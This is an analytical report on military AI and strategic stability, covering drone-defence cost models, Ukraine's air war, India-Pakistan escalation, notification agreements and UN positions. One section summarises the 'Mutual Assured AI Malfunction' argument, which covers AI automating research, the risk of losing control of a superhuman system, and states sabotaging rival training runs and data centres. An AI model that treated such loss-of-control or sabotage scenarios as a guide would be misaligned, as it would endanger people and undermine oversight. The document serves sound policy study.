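In one model of cyberattacks, both sides look for unknown flaws in the defender's software, and the attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed. Suppose there are 100 flaws and each side finds them at random. If each finds 20, the attacker is left with 16 usable flaws on average (20 × 80/100). If each finds 50, the attacker has 25. At 80 each, the number falls back to 16, and at 100 it is zero. More searching by both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later. In practice, developers keep adding new flaws, so the defender reaches the later stage only by finding flaws faster than they appear. The *International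 AI Safety Report 2026* warns that tools for finding flaws help both attackers and defenders, and that their effect on the balance between the two is sometimes unpredictable.

Ground invasions follow the same pattern in a second model. A front has ten sectors, each with room for one division per side, and the attacker loses two soldiers for every defender it overcomes. If each army has two divisions, the defender must spread them thinly, while the attacker can mass in two sectors and get 1.2 divisions through. If each army has five divisions, the defender can put half a division in every sector, and no attackers get through.

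Missile defence probably lacks this turning point. If a defender fires r interceptors at each of A missiles, and each interceptor works with probability P, the average number of missiles that get through is

A × (1 − P)^r

If P, the chance that an interceptor stops its missile, is 0.8 and the defender fires one interceptor per missile, then on average 2 missiles out of 10 get through, or 200 out of 1,000. When both sides spend a hundred times as much, the defender suffers a hundred times as many hits. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a defender could fill the sky with missiles, since the missiles would get in one another's way. Drones can hover, coordinate and attack several targets in turn, so a large enough defensive swarm might manage it. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this plausible but far from certain.

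Whether an advantage for attack always makes states worse off is also disputed. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. In the model, both states do best when defence has a strong advantage. They do worst when attack has an intermediate advantage, because deterrence then takes heavy spending. When attack has a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be shorter and cheaper.

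### What it costs to stop a drone raid

For drones, the balance between attack and defence depends heavily on price. Suppose an attacker sends 300 drones that cost $30,000 each, or $9 million in all. If the defender destroys each drone with a $500,000 interceptor missile, the defence costs $150 million, about 17 times as much as the attack. The defender may instead spend its money on bombing launch sites and factories, which would make its neighbours feel more threatened.

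Now suppose the defender has guided interceptor drones that cost $3,000 and succeed one time in three. It needs about 900 of them, for $2.7 million, and k falls to 0.3. In general,

k = c / (P × a)

where c is the price of an interceptor, P its chance of success and a the price of an attacking drone. At these prices the defender breaks even with an interceptor that works only one time in ten. AI could help by raising P, for instance with recognition software that steers the interceptor in its last seconds, if the software does not add much to c.

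| Defence against 300 drones | Price of each interceptor | Chance of success | Cost of the defence | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles | $500,000 | 1 | $150 million | 16.7 |
| Interceptor drones | $3,000 | 1 in 3 | $2.7 million | 0.3 |
| The same interceptor drones against faster attackers | $3,000 | 1 in 20 | $18 million | 2 |

The calculation leaves out radars and crews, and it assumes there is time for another shot after a miss. It also leaves out the value of the drone's target. Firing a $500,000 missile to save a $20 million transformer makes sense, though a country may not be able to do it every night.

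Decoys improve the attacker's position. Russia launched 5,131 Shahed-type drones in December 2025, of which 3,065 were strike drones and the rest were decoys, according to *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026). If 120 of the 300 drones in the example are $5,000 decoys that the defender can't recognise, the raid costs $6 million, the missiles still cost $150 million, and k rises to 25.

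### Ukraine's air war

*Will the Drone Always Get Through?* (2022) drew on radar engineering and air defence practice to challenge the common belief that drones favour the attacker. The war in Ukraine has since given some support to both views. Most of the wartime figures come from Ukrainian officials, and outsiders can't easily check them.

Russia launched more than 54,000 Shahed-type drones in 2025, each costing up to $50,000, according to Just Security, an American law and policy journal. Ukraine responded mainly with cheap interceptor drones. Its forces received twice as many in the first months of 2026 as in all of 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine doubled all of 2025's interceptor drones in just four months* (2026). In April, an adviser to the defence minister said that interceptors costing up to $3,000 on average allowed Ukraine to stop up to 90% of Shahed-type drones (Levytska,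 2026, *Ukrainian P1-Sun drones intercept more than 3,000 Shahed-type drones*). At these maximum prices, Ukraine could use 16 interceptors against each drone and still spend less than Russia.

Russia then shifted towards new jet-powered drones. Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi (2026), in *A war of drones*, found that Russian launches declined noticeably after May, but that launches of the jet-powered drones rose from about 350 in June to 1,500 in July and the share that Ukraine intercepted fell. The new drones fly at up to 650 kilometres an hour. A Ukrainian member of parliament quoted in NV's *Mass-producing affordable drone interceptors is Ukraine's next major hurdle* (2026) said that engineers could design interceptors to match them, but that making these cheaply in large numbers was much harder. According to Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save $25,000*, stopping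 one jet-powered drone cost from $2,000 to $4 million, depending on the method. Russia's costs rose too. Meduza's *Putin claims that Ukraine has no 'antidote' to Russia's new jet-powered drones* (2026) judged that the new drones had lost the chief advantage of the earlier models, their low price.

Ukraine's commander-in-chief said that by 6 December the country was stopping at least 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones and 95–100% of the older drones (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). President Zelenskyy had earlier said that Ukraine intercepted about 55% of the 2,730 jet-powered drones launched in September, which means about 300 a week escaped. In one week of late November Ukraine shot down 77%, but 255 still escaped (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*). That implies about 1,100 launches in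 the week, far more than the September rate. The share that escaped had roughly halved since September, but the number had fallen by only about 15%. The missile formula predicts this result when each interceptor can destroy only one target. Some of the drones that escaped will have crashed or missed, so fewer than 255 hit their targets.

The defence also became more expensive again. F-16 fighters shot down 40% of the jets that were destroyed, and Ukraine was short of air-to-air missiles for the F-16s.

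It is unclear how much of this was due to AI, because the published counts don't separate interceptors that steered themselves from those flown by pilots. Many clearly had pilots, since Russia fitted some drones with infrared spotlights to blind the pilots (Air Force Times, *Novel interceptor drones bend air defense economics in Ukraine's favor*, 2026). Faster drones leave pilots less time to react, which gives both armies a reason to automate. So far the war is better evidence about cheap drones than about AI, and it suggests that either side's advantage may last only a few months.

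### Rich and poor militaries

Several governments told the UN Secretary-General that AI could deepen technological inequality between states. This seems likely for uses that need many chips, satellites or specialists, such as tracking nuclear forces. Larger states also have an advantage in ordinary production. UNITED24 Media's *How Did Russia Go From Testing Jet Drones to Producing 3,000* reports that Russia went from experimental jet drones to making 3,000 a month in about two and a half years. Ukraine, whose military budget is less than half of Russia's, countered the drones partly with American-designed fighters that it could not have built itself.

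There is also good evidence that cheap technology narrows the gap between richer and poorer militaries. Just Security estimates that Ukraine makes six to nine times as many drones as Russia per working-age person. *These are Ukraine's $1,000 interceptor drones the Pentagon wants to buy* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the United States and its allies asked Ukraine for help in March 2026, after using up billions of dollars' worth of missiles in three days.

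AI can both widen and narrow these gaps because its effect depends on the military task. A weak state can often afford to inflict heavy losses on an invader, but controlling the air over another country takes far more money. Jervis thought that small states benefit most when defence has a strong advantage. In *Revisiting the offense-defense balance*, Cogan and Panda think drones could strengthen Taiwan's defence against China, but only if Taiwan buys them cheaply, can keep making them under attack, and adapts to Chinese countermeasures.

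The spread of technology can favour the attacker. A rich state can often protect itself from cheap copies by having better AI and more of it, but *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that this defence fails where a capability inherently favours attack. For instance, a very good protein model may still not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. A lead also protects less once the technology stops improving, because the followers catch up. Cheap weapons can also pass to armed groups as easily as to small states.

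### Preventive attack on an AI project

A government that expects a rival to pull far ahead may prefer to attack before that happens. Strategists call this preventive attack, and distinguish it from pre-emption, which aims to forestall an attack that seems imminent. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) apply the idea to AI systems far more capable than people. They expect that AI could one day take over AI research. If this made research ten times as fast, the leading country would gain a decade of progress in a year, perhaps including weapons that neutralise its rivals' nuclear deterrents. Rivals would also be in danger if the leader lost control of its system. They would therefore sabotage the project, and a government that foresaw this would not attempt it.

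Hendrycks and colleagues call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They present it as a description of states' incentives and say it already applies to the leading AI powers. A state could begin with spying, then secretly sabotage a training run, then openly launch cyberattacks on power or cooling systems. Missile strikes on data centres and wider hostilities come last, and Hendrycks and colleagues think the strikes would probably be unnecessary.

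An inequality shows what the argument depends on. Let m be the chance that the project gives the rival dominance, L the loss if it does, s the share of that risk that sabotage removes, and C the cost of sabotage, including retaliation. Sabotage looks better when

m > C / (s × L)

If L is 100, C is 10 and s is 1, a 10% chance of dominance is enough to justify an attack. If sabotage only delays the project and s is 0.3, the threshold rises to 33%. Hendrycks and colleagues treat L as national survival, which makes the threshold low. A leader who doubts that any AI system could bring dominance would see little reason to attack.

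The rival would also have to estimate m, and progress in software is hard to see from outside. A data centre used to train a dangerous system may look much like one used to answer customers' questions. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that spying on AI companies is easy, and that the threat of sabotage would give governments a reason to accept inspections. They suggest that AI inspectors could check a site and report only whether it complied. They admit that this is speculative.

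Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, but they also value attacks that look like ordinary training failures. Such an attack might slow a project, but it would not deter a rival who took it for a bug. An open attack would be a clearer warning but is more likely to provoke retaliation. They propose that governments agree beforehand on what each step of the escalation ladder means, so that neither side misreads an attack.

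The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also weaker than the name suggests. Second-strike forces allow nuclear rivals to wait, but sabotage works only before a project succeeds, so a government that thinks its rival is close has a reason to hurry. Hendrycks and colleagues propose reducing the danger by keeping data centres vulnerable, much as the 1972 treaty on missile defences did with both superpowers. They note that burying a data centre would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one. But even a rumour of fortification could lead a government to attack while it still could.

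Their historical examples are mixed evidence. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, which shows that governments do think this way, but it then let China build the bomb.

### Whether "arms race" describes the spending

Persi Paoli and colleagues describe a "potential" AI arms race that could worsen regional and international tensions. In an arms race, two rivals build up their forces quickly, each in response to the other. The defence analyst Paul Scharre doubts that the United States and China are in a spending race. In an interview summarised by Luisa Rodriguez, he says AI accounts for roughly 1% of the Pentagon's budget and prefers to call the rivalry an "adoption competition".

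The 1% figure probably understates what the Pentagon gets, because private companies pay for much of the research. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2025 that investment in AI training had doubled every year for nearly a decade. Armed forces can buy the results without paying for the development, so a modest budget could still support a rapid build-up. But commercial investment is weak evidence of an arms race, since companies would compete for customers even if the two governments were on good terms.

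The term "arms race" fits Russia and Ukraine better. Ukraine multiplied its interceptors, Russia turned to jet drones, and Ukraine began work on faster interceptors. President Zelenskyy says Russian documents show plans to spend $12 billion on jet drones and loitering munitions (drones that circle before striking) in 2027 (Zoria, 2026, *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*). However, the two countries are at war and would be buying weapons quickly in any case. To show a peacetime race in military AI, researchers would need several years of data on both rivals' purchases, and signs that each side bought more because the other had.

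## South Asia: India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan are the only nuclear-armed states that have used air power against each other's territory. They did so briefly in 2019 and on a much larger scale in May 2025, according to the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025). Their governments disagree about military AI. Pakistan argues that AI in conventional forces could help turn a small war into a nuclear one and that the UN should discuss it in the same forum as nuclear weapons. India wants rules on how armed forces use AI and did not mention nuclear weapons when it gave the UN its views in 2025.

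### Why this pair is a hard case

India and Pakistan have recurring crises, and each of the last three went further than the one before. After militants killed 19 Indian soldiers at Uri in 2016, Indian troops raided across the Line of Control, the de facto border in Kashmir. After a bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary troops at Pulwama in 2019, Indian aircraft bombed a site in Pakistan itself. In 2025 India fired missiles at targets in Punjab, Pakistan's political and military heartland. India blames Pakistan for the attacks on Indian territory, and Pakistan denies responsibility.

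Missile flight times are short. Ignoring air resistance and the curvature of the earth, a ballistic missile fired at 45 degrees covers a distance R in a time of roughly

T = √(2R/g)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. Islamabad and New Delhi are about 700 kilometres apart, which gives a little over six minutes. At 300 kilometres the time is about four minutes, compared with half an hour for a missile flying between continents. Leaders could hardly assess a warning and act on it in that time, whatever software they had, so they depend on having weapons that would survive an attack.

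India has much stronger conventional forces than Pakistan. It spent about $86 billion on its armed forces in 2024, while Pakistan spent about $10 billion, although India also has to prepare for a war with China. The Hindustan Times commentary *Pakistan’s military build-up and the strategic test facing India* (November 2026) concluded that India retained the military advantage but would have to keep modernising to sustain it.

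The two countries' nuclear policies reflect this imbalance. India has pledged not to use nuclear weapons first, except in response to a major chemical or biological attack. Pakistan refuses to rule out first use because it may need nuclear weapons to stop India's larger army. In 2011 it tested the Nasr, a nuclear-capable missile with a range of only 60 kilometres, meant for use against an Indian invasion.

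India's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first reassures Pakistan less than it might, because India could attack Pakistan's nuclear launchers with accurate conventional missiles without breaking the pledge. Pakistan has no ballistic missile submarines, and its missile trucks have far less territory to hide in than Russian or Chinese ones. Better tracking software is therefore a greater threat to Pakistan than to the larger nuclear powers, and Pakistan might respond by dispersing and readying its weapons earlier in a crisis.

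### Pakistan's argument

Pakistan set out its case in April 2025, a month before the conflict, in a submission printed in the UN Secretary-General's 2025 report on military AI. The reasoning has four steps:

1. AI speeds up conventional fighting. Decision-support systems and autonomous weapons leave officials less time to decide and diplomats less time to intervene, and they make force more tempting to use.
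2. Where both sides have nuclear weapons, conventional fighting can turn nuclear. Automated responses make this more likely because conventional and nuclear forces are entangled, for instance when they share bases or radars.
3. AI-assisted intelligence can give a state "a false sense of confidence" that it could destroy a rival's nuclear forces in a first strike.
4. States should therefore negotiate restraint on military AI together with nuclear restraint.

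Pakistan wants the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva to take the lead on these strategic risks, and proposed a new agenda item there in 2023. It suggests that states commit to keeping human judgement in decisions to use nuclear weapons, ban the use of AI to target nuclear command systems or manipulate their data, and limit the deployment and use of AI capabilities that could initiate pre-emptive strikes. Pakistan also wants a legally binding ban, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, on autonomous weapons that operate without human control.

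After the conflict, Pakistan made the argument more specific. At a Security Council debate in September 2025, its defence minister, Khawaja Asif, said that one nuclear-armed state had used autonomous munitions and fast, dual-capable cruise missiles against another for the first time. Dual-capable missiles can carry nuclear or conventional warheads. India describes its BrahMos cruise missile as a conventional weapon.

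The link between conventional and nuclear war is the best-supported part of the argument, but Pakistan's policy creates much of it. An Indian diplomat could reply that if Pakistan fears nuclear escalation, it should adopt a no-first-use policy. For Pakistan, that would mean giving up its main protection against India's stronger army.

The claim about speed is less certain, since faster analysis can also give leaders more time. Singling out AI also needs a further justification, because supersonic missiles speed up war too. Pakistan partly answers this objection, because its position on AI extends an older, broader proposal. Since 1998 it has offered India a "strategic restraint regime" that would link nuclear weapons, missiles and the conventional balance. India has never accepted, partly because limits agreed with Pakistan would also constrain its military options against China.

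Holding talks on AI in the Conference on Disarmament creates a practical problem, because its consensus rule lets any member hold them up. Pakistan values the rule because it protects every member's vital interests, and has used it since 2009 to hold up talks on a treaty to ban the production of material for nuclear weapons. India could do the same to talks on AI.

### India's position

In its roughly one-page submission in the same UN report, India says that discussion must start from the reality that armed forces are already adopting AI quickly. It supports collective efforts to regulate military AI "appropriately", provided that they regulate applications and uses rather than the technology itself. It says these efforts should also respect the right of self-defence and differences in national capacity. India considers human judgement and oversight essential, and thinks AI could help armed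 forces comply with international humanitarian law. It is developing a framework for assessing defence AI that covers reliability, safety, transparency, fairness and privacy.

India's votes show the same caution about new international rules. In 2023 it voted against the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, arguing that the expert group in Geneva was the right place for the subject. The December 2025 resolution on AI in nuclear command passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026). Neither India nor Pakistan voted against it, and no nuclear-armed state voted in favour, so both must have abstained or did not vote. Pakistan's lack of support seems inconsistent with its own call for a commitment to human control.

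Indian analysts at the Observer Research Foundation, a think tank in New Delhi, see little sign that India will automate its nuclear command in the short to medium term, because political leaders keep tight control of the weapons. They describe India's defence AI sector as "nascent". But they argue that, with two nuclear-armed neighbours, India can't risk a rigid doctrine while others adopt AI on the battlefield.

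India focuses on humanitarian law, and its submission does not mention inadvertent nuclear escalation, the danger that worries Pakistan most. The law requires that a target be military and that the harm to civilians not be excessive. Destroying an air defence radar in open country would easily meet both requirements but could still lead to such escalation.

### Four days in May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, a tourist area in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which called the attack a false-flag operation. On 7 May India struck nine sites it described as terrorist infrastructure and avoided Pakistani military targets. Within hours Pakistan shot down several Indian aircraft. It claimed six, while the Stimson Center found evidence for up to four.

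The targets then changed. The National Bureau of Asian Research's *The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict* reports that Pakistani drones attacked Indian bases in 15 places that night. On 8 May Indian drones hit Pakistani radars, and Pakistan sent missiles and drones against 36 locations. By 10 May India was striking air bases across Pakistan, including Nur Khan in Rawalpindi, close to the headquarters of the organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. The two armies' directors of military operations agreed a ceasefire over their hotline that day, after American diplomacy.

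Kimball and Liang (2025), in *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange*, call the conflict the worst direct violence between the two countries since the Kargil War of 1999, though fewer than 200 people died. For the first time, India fired cruise missiles at Pakistan and Pakistan fired conventional ballistic missiles at India. It was also the first time both had used drones to do damage, not just to smuggle or spy.

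| Side | System | Use | Evidence of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | BrahMos and SCALP-EG cruise missiles | Strikes deep inside Pakistan | No public evidence |
| India | Loitering munitions, which Pakistan identified as Israeli-made Harops | Attacks on air defence radars | Can home in on radar signals by themselves, which does not require modern AI |
| India | Akashteer, a network that combines radar data for air defence units | Defence against drones and missiles | Automated, but the part played by AI is unclear |
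| India | Army intelligence software | Merging and sorting sensor data | An Indian general says it used AI |
| Pakistan | Fatah-I and Fatah-II ballistic missiles | Strikes on Indian bases | No public evidence |
| Pakistan | Drones, some of which India identified as Turkish-made Songars | Raids on bases and other sites | No public evidence |

The clearest claim about AI comes from Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni, who ran the Indian army's information systems during the conflict. He said in October 2025 that AI had helped the army combine data from many sensors, analyse electronic intelligence and forecast the weather for long-range fire. He was praising his own service, and outsiders cannot check how much difference AI made. Pakistan's air force has had an AI centre since 2020 but has published little about what the centre contributed.

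Asif's "autonomous munitions" were probably the Harops. A weapon that circles until it detects a radar and then dives on it sets the time of its own attack, so "autonomous" is defensible. But armed forces have had such weapons since the 1990s, well before today's AI. The conflict is therefore much better evidence about drones and precise missiles than about AI.

### Whether AI set the pace

At consultations held in 2025 by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, participants worried that AI might accelerate conventional escalation in South Asia and so lead to nuclear use (Afina, *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*). This was a concern about what could happen. Applying it to the May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan makes it a claim about what did happen, which can be compared with the dates of events.

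India took 15 days to respond to the attack at Pahalgam, longer than the 11 days it took after Uri and the 12 after Pulwama. Once the fighting started, the two sides made major moves about once or twice a day, which is fast for cabinet decisions but very slow for a computer. The pace was similar in 2019, when neither side used attack drones and Pakistan answered India's air strike the next day.

Uncrewed weapons may still have contributed to escalation. They let each side attack many places at once without risking a pilot. According to the Stimson Center, there is no evidence that any crewed aircraft crossed into the other side's airspace. Strikes on radars also prepared the way for heavier strikes on bases. But the drones may equally have delayed worse attacks. India's defences seem to have stopped most of them, and after 7 May Pakistan did almost no visible damage to Indian forces. A failed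 raid puts less pressure on a government to retaliate than one that kills soldiers. Without drones, Pakistan might have done nothing on those nights, or it might have fired its ballistic missiles sooner.

Political choices explain much of the pace. India had decided to show that no part of Pakistan was out of reach. Hindustan Times' *‘Once the Pakistanis picked up the phone…’* (2026) reports that General Anil Chauhan, India's defence chief at the time, later said a key principle was to deliver the final strike in any escalation. This principle resembles the automatic reply rules that could produce a "flash war", except that people apply it. If both governments insist on striking last, the exchange can't end until one of them gives way or believes it has already succeeded. Chauhan also said that India had planned further waves of strikes in advance, which means commanders did not need software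 to produce targets quickly.

In Hindustan Times' *'Pakistan asked for ceasefire, we kept them waiting'* (2026), Chauhan says Pakistan asked for a ceasefire because it believed its own strikes had worked. If he is right, a mistaken assessment helped to stop the fighting, and software that measured the damage correctly might have prolonged it. However, Chauhan has an interest in describing Pakistan's strikes as failures, and damage to Pakistani air bases and pressure from Washington are at least as plausible explanations for the request.

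Both sides also seem to have thought the risk was manageable. McClafferty (2026) interviewed 30 Indian and Pakistani experts, former diplomats and former officers for *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*. She concludes that the two sides saw little reason to use nuclear weapons first and believed they could control escalation, and that this encouraged them to take greater conventional risks. Her interviewees had not made the decisions themselves and were looking back at a crisis that had ended well. But their view fits the conduct of both governments, which made fewer open nuclear threats than in many earlier crises.

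McClafferty places the crisis in a model by the political scientists Mark Bell and Julia Macdonald, which sorts nuclear crises by two conditions.

| | Leaders can control escalation | Leaders can't fully control escalation |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak incentive to use nuclear weapons first** | Stability–instability: limited fighting under a nuclear ceiling | Brinkmanship: each side exploits the shared risk of losing control |
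| **Strong incentive to use nuclear weapons first** | Staircase: deliberate steps that may include nuclear use | Firestorm: both dangers at once |

She finds that the May 2025 crisis fits the stability–instability type. AI could push a later crisis towards another type in two ways. Automated replies or false data would make escalation harder to control, as in the brinkmanship type. Software that found Pakistan's mobile missile launchers would strengthen the incentive to use nuclear weapons early, as in the staircase type. Pakistan warns of both in its submission. No public evidence shows that either happened in 2025.

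AI had its most visible effect on public information. An AI-forged video appeared to show Pakistan's military spokesman admitting the loss of two fighter jets, and several Indian news outlets reported it as real. There is no sign that either government acted on it. Brookings' *Lessons for the next India-Pakistan war* predicts that information operations will become central to wartime planning, particularly in Pakistan, and that Indian leaders will face stronger political pressure to react hastily after a terrorist attack. A convincing forgery in the first hours after such an attack could add to that pressure.

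Neither government has published when its officers received warnings, chose targets and gave orders, so outsiders cannot tell whether software shortened those steps. It is also unclear whether Pakistan changed the readiness of its nuclear forces. On 10 May its military announced a meeting of the authority that controls nuclear weapons, but the defence minister then denied that it had taken place.

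### Since the ceasefire

The ceasefire has largely held. In July 2026 Indian troops exchanged fire for about two hours on the Line of Control in the Rajouri sector. *На участке линии разграничения Индии и Пакистана произошла перестрелка* (Kunitsyna, 2026), citing the Indian channel NDTV, describes this as the first major violation since May 2025, after some smaller ones. NDTV's unnamed sources said the troops had stopped militants from crossing.

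Both countries are buying weapons for a conflict like the last one. In August 2025 Pakistan announced a new army command for conventional missiles, and India announced a national air and missile defence programme. According to Hasnain's *Beyond Conventional War*, a Turkish company agreed in September 2026 to supply Pakistan with 100,000 first-person-view attack drones over three years, with some local production. A pilot steers this type of drone through an onboard camera. Most can fly no more than a few tens of kilometres, so they would matter more along the Line of Control than in strikes on distant bases. Hasnain, a retired Indian general, worries that such cheap technology could change both irregular warfare and the conventional balance.

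India's current defence chief, General N. S. Raja Subramani, has warned that inexpensive weapons are changing the economics of war, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Million-dollar missile’ vs ‘$3,000 drone’* (2026). Like Ukraine, India therefore has a strong reason to look for cheaper defences, but automating them would leave officers less time to identify an intruder.

India's defence ministry reported 863 drone intrusions in 2025–26, though only nine along the international border in Jammu and Kashmir, according to Kashmir Life's *9 Drone Intrusions Reported Along Jammu Kashmir International Border in 2025-26*. Smugglers also fly drones across the frontier, so these figures don't show how many of the flights were military. In a crisis, an air defence crew would also have difficulty telling a military drone from a smuggler's, and would have only minutes to decide.

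### What the notification agreements cover

India and Pakistan have an unusually detailed set of agreements for preventing accidents and misunderstandings. The two countries negotiated all of them before either had many armed drones, and none mentions AI.

| Agreement | Main duty | Application to drones and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear installations (1988) | Not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and to exchange lists of them every January | Applies to any means of attack, including drones, but not to radars or command posts |
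| Military exercises (1991) | To give notice of large exercises | Thresholds count army formations, warships and air commands, so a drone exercise could fall below them |
| Airspace violations (1991) | To keep combat aircraft 10 kilometres from the other's airspace | Lists fighters, bombers, reconnaissance aircraft, jet trainers and armed helicopters, without mentioning uncrewed aircraft |
| Ballistic missile tests (2005) | To give at least three days' notice | Leaves out cruise missiles and drones |
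| Nuclear weapon accidents (2007) | To report accidents that could spread radiation or risk nuclear war | Would apply to a software fault only if it caused such an accident |

The airspace agreement comes closest to covering drones. One government could argue that a surveillance drone is a reconnaissance aircraft and must stay 10 kilometres from the other country's airspace. The other could answer that the negotiators meant aircraft with pilots. The agreement also requires each side to investigate accidental violations promptly and tell the other's air force what it found, which would be useful if a drone's navigation software failed. The two governments could settle whether the agreement covers drones by issuing a short joint statement that "aircraft" includes uncrewed ones.

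The agreement on missile tests has a more serious gap. It omits cruise missiles, including Pakistan's Babur and the BrahMos, one of the main weapons India used in 2025. In March 2022, an Indian crew launched an unarmed BrahMos by mistake, and it flew over Pakistan for less than four minutes before crashing near the town of Mian Chanu. India publicly acknowledged the error two days later, and Pakistan complained that it had received no immediate warning. Even an agreement that included cruise missiles would not have required advance notice, because the launch was not a planned test, and Pakistan needed a call within minutes.

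The hotline between the directors of military operations could carry such a call, since the two officers can discuss any weapon. They used it to end the fighting in 2025. But the officer making the call has to know that something has gone wrong and persuade the other that it was an accident. A crew whose missile strays knows at once that it gave no order to attack, whereas the operators of a drone that selects its own route or target might need hours to work out why it crossed the border. Afina reports that participants in the UNIDIR consultations stressed the importance of confidence-building measures for this region. Pakistan's submission also proposes that the UN Disarmament Commission draw up guidelines on such measures for military AI, at the global and regional levels. India and Pakistan could extend their own agreements without waiting for these guidelines, for example by promising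 to report any stray drone even before they know the cause.

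## The United States, Russia, China and their allies

The United States, Russia and China, which have the three largest nuclear arsenals, mostly treat military AI and nuclear weapons as separate subjects, while Pakistan wants governments to discuss them together. American officials worry about losing their country's lead in AI and about powerful models reaching people who would misuse them. Russia objects more to Western proposals for controlling military AI than to the technology itself. China warns that other powers may use AI to seek military superiority. America's allies want to keep their own forces effective, so most of them would rather have rules on how military AI is used than limits on having it.

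### The American reversal

In 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on responsible military use of AI and autonomy, a set of non-binding principles that include legal reviews, oversight and a well-defined purpose for each system. In 2024 it voted for the UN General Assembly's first resolution on military AI. In November 2025 it voted against a similar resolution in the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. Only Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi did the same, according to Klare (2025), *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The American delegation said the resolution risked leading to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology".

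The resolution controls very little. It encourages states to address the opportunities and risks of military AI and provides for a three-day meeting in 2026 to exchange views and consider next steps. The American objection is therefore about where such talks could lead. The objection has some basis, because Egypt, Pakistan and others want the process to end in binding law, but the United States could refuse to join any resulting treaty. A defender of the American vote might answer that even non-binding rules restrain governments with critical voters and a free press more than they restrain others.

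Klare connects the vote to President Trump's call for American "global dominance" in AI. Trump has maintained this position. At a meeting with Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

The UN Secretary-General's 2025 report on military AI includes submissions from 31 governments, but not the United States. The clearest recent statements of American concerns come from the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who has led the AI talks with China. He said on *The Axios Show* that Chinese models that anyone can download are 80% or 90% as powerful as American ones and have no guardrails (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). He also called American companies'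 technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). These concerns are about competition and misuse rather than a nuclear first strike.

American defence policy also puts speed first. In January 2026, the Pentagon issued an AI strategy that set out to build an "AI-first" force and to give troops new commercial models within 30 days of their public release. The strategy accepted some risk from imperfect systems in order to move quickly. Strategic Command uses AI to interpret data, and the Golden Dome plan would expand missile defence. A rival could reasonably fear that, together, these efforts are making the United States better at finding the rival's missiles and at stopping any that survive a first strike, even if nobody in Washington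 is planning one.

### Russia's preference for existing law

Russia says in its UN submission that there are "no convincing grounds" for new restrictions on AI weapons or for changes to international law. It considers even voluntary rules on "responsible" use premature, because Western countries base them on criteria not found in international law. It also argues against urgent bans on highly automated weapons already in service, saying that automation makes them accurate and effective in fast-moving combat.

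Russia accepts that people should control AI weapons and remain responsible for decisions to use force. But it wants each state to choose its own methods of control. Those it lists include limiting a weapon's targets, operating time and area of use, testing it in realistic conditions, and being able to switch it off. Russia would let either a human operator or "an upper-level control system" intervene. This appears to allow one machine to supervise another, provided that an official assigned the task and remained responsible for it. Russia rejects the phrase "meaningful human control" because it says the phrase has no legal force.

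Russia also argues that AI weapons can reduce the harm caused by operators' mistakes, their mental or physical state, or their "moral, religious or ethical beliefs". Other governments told the Secretary-General that AI could leave less room for compassion and moral reasoning. Russia has a point about mental state, because exhausted or vengeful soldiers do commit crimes. But a soldier's moral beliefs can also stop him from carrying out an unlawful order.

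In the submission, Russia does not mention nuclear weapons, escalation or strategic stability, although it often complains elsewhere that missile defence and NATO threaten strategic stability. The only danger it identifies from the spread of AI weapons is that non-state actors could acquire them and use them illegally.

Russia's choice of forum suits these views. It prefers the expert group on autonomous weapons, which decides by consensus, and would also accept talks in the UN Disarmament Commission. It opposes any additional forum, and it calls the summits on responsible military AI divisive because, it says, the organisers left out major developers such as Russia. In its submission, Russia welcomed the 2024 resolution, but it voted against the 2025 one, which called for the new three-day meeting. Egypt also argues against competing forums, and the argument is reasonable. But Egypt wants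 a single UN process that would produce binding rules, and Russia could block such rules in a forum that decides by consensus.

Russia's programmes give it reasons to avoid limits. It is at war and makes attack drones in large numbers, and its Poseidon torpedo would have to steer itself over long distances. In 2022, its armed forces adopted a concept for developing and using AI weapons.

### China's objection to superiority

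In its submission, China asks all countries, "especially the major Powers", not to seek "absolute military superiority" through AI or undermine the legitimate security interests of others. It wants people to remain responsible, relevant weapons to stay under human control, and states to avoid miscalculation and an arms race. It supports a governance framework with universal participation, in which the UN plays its "due role".

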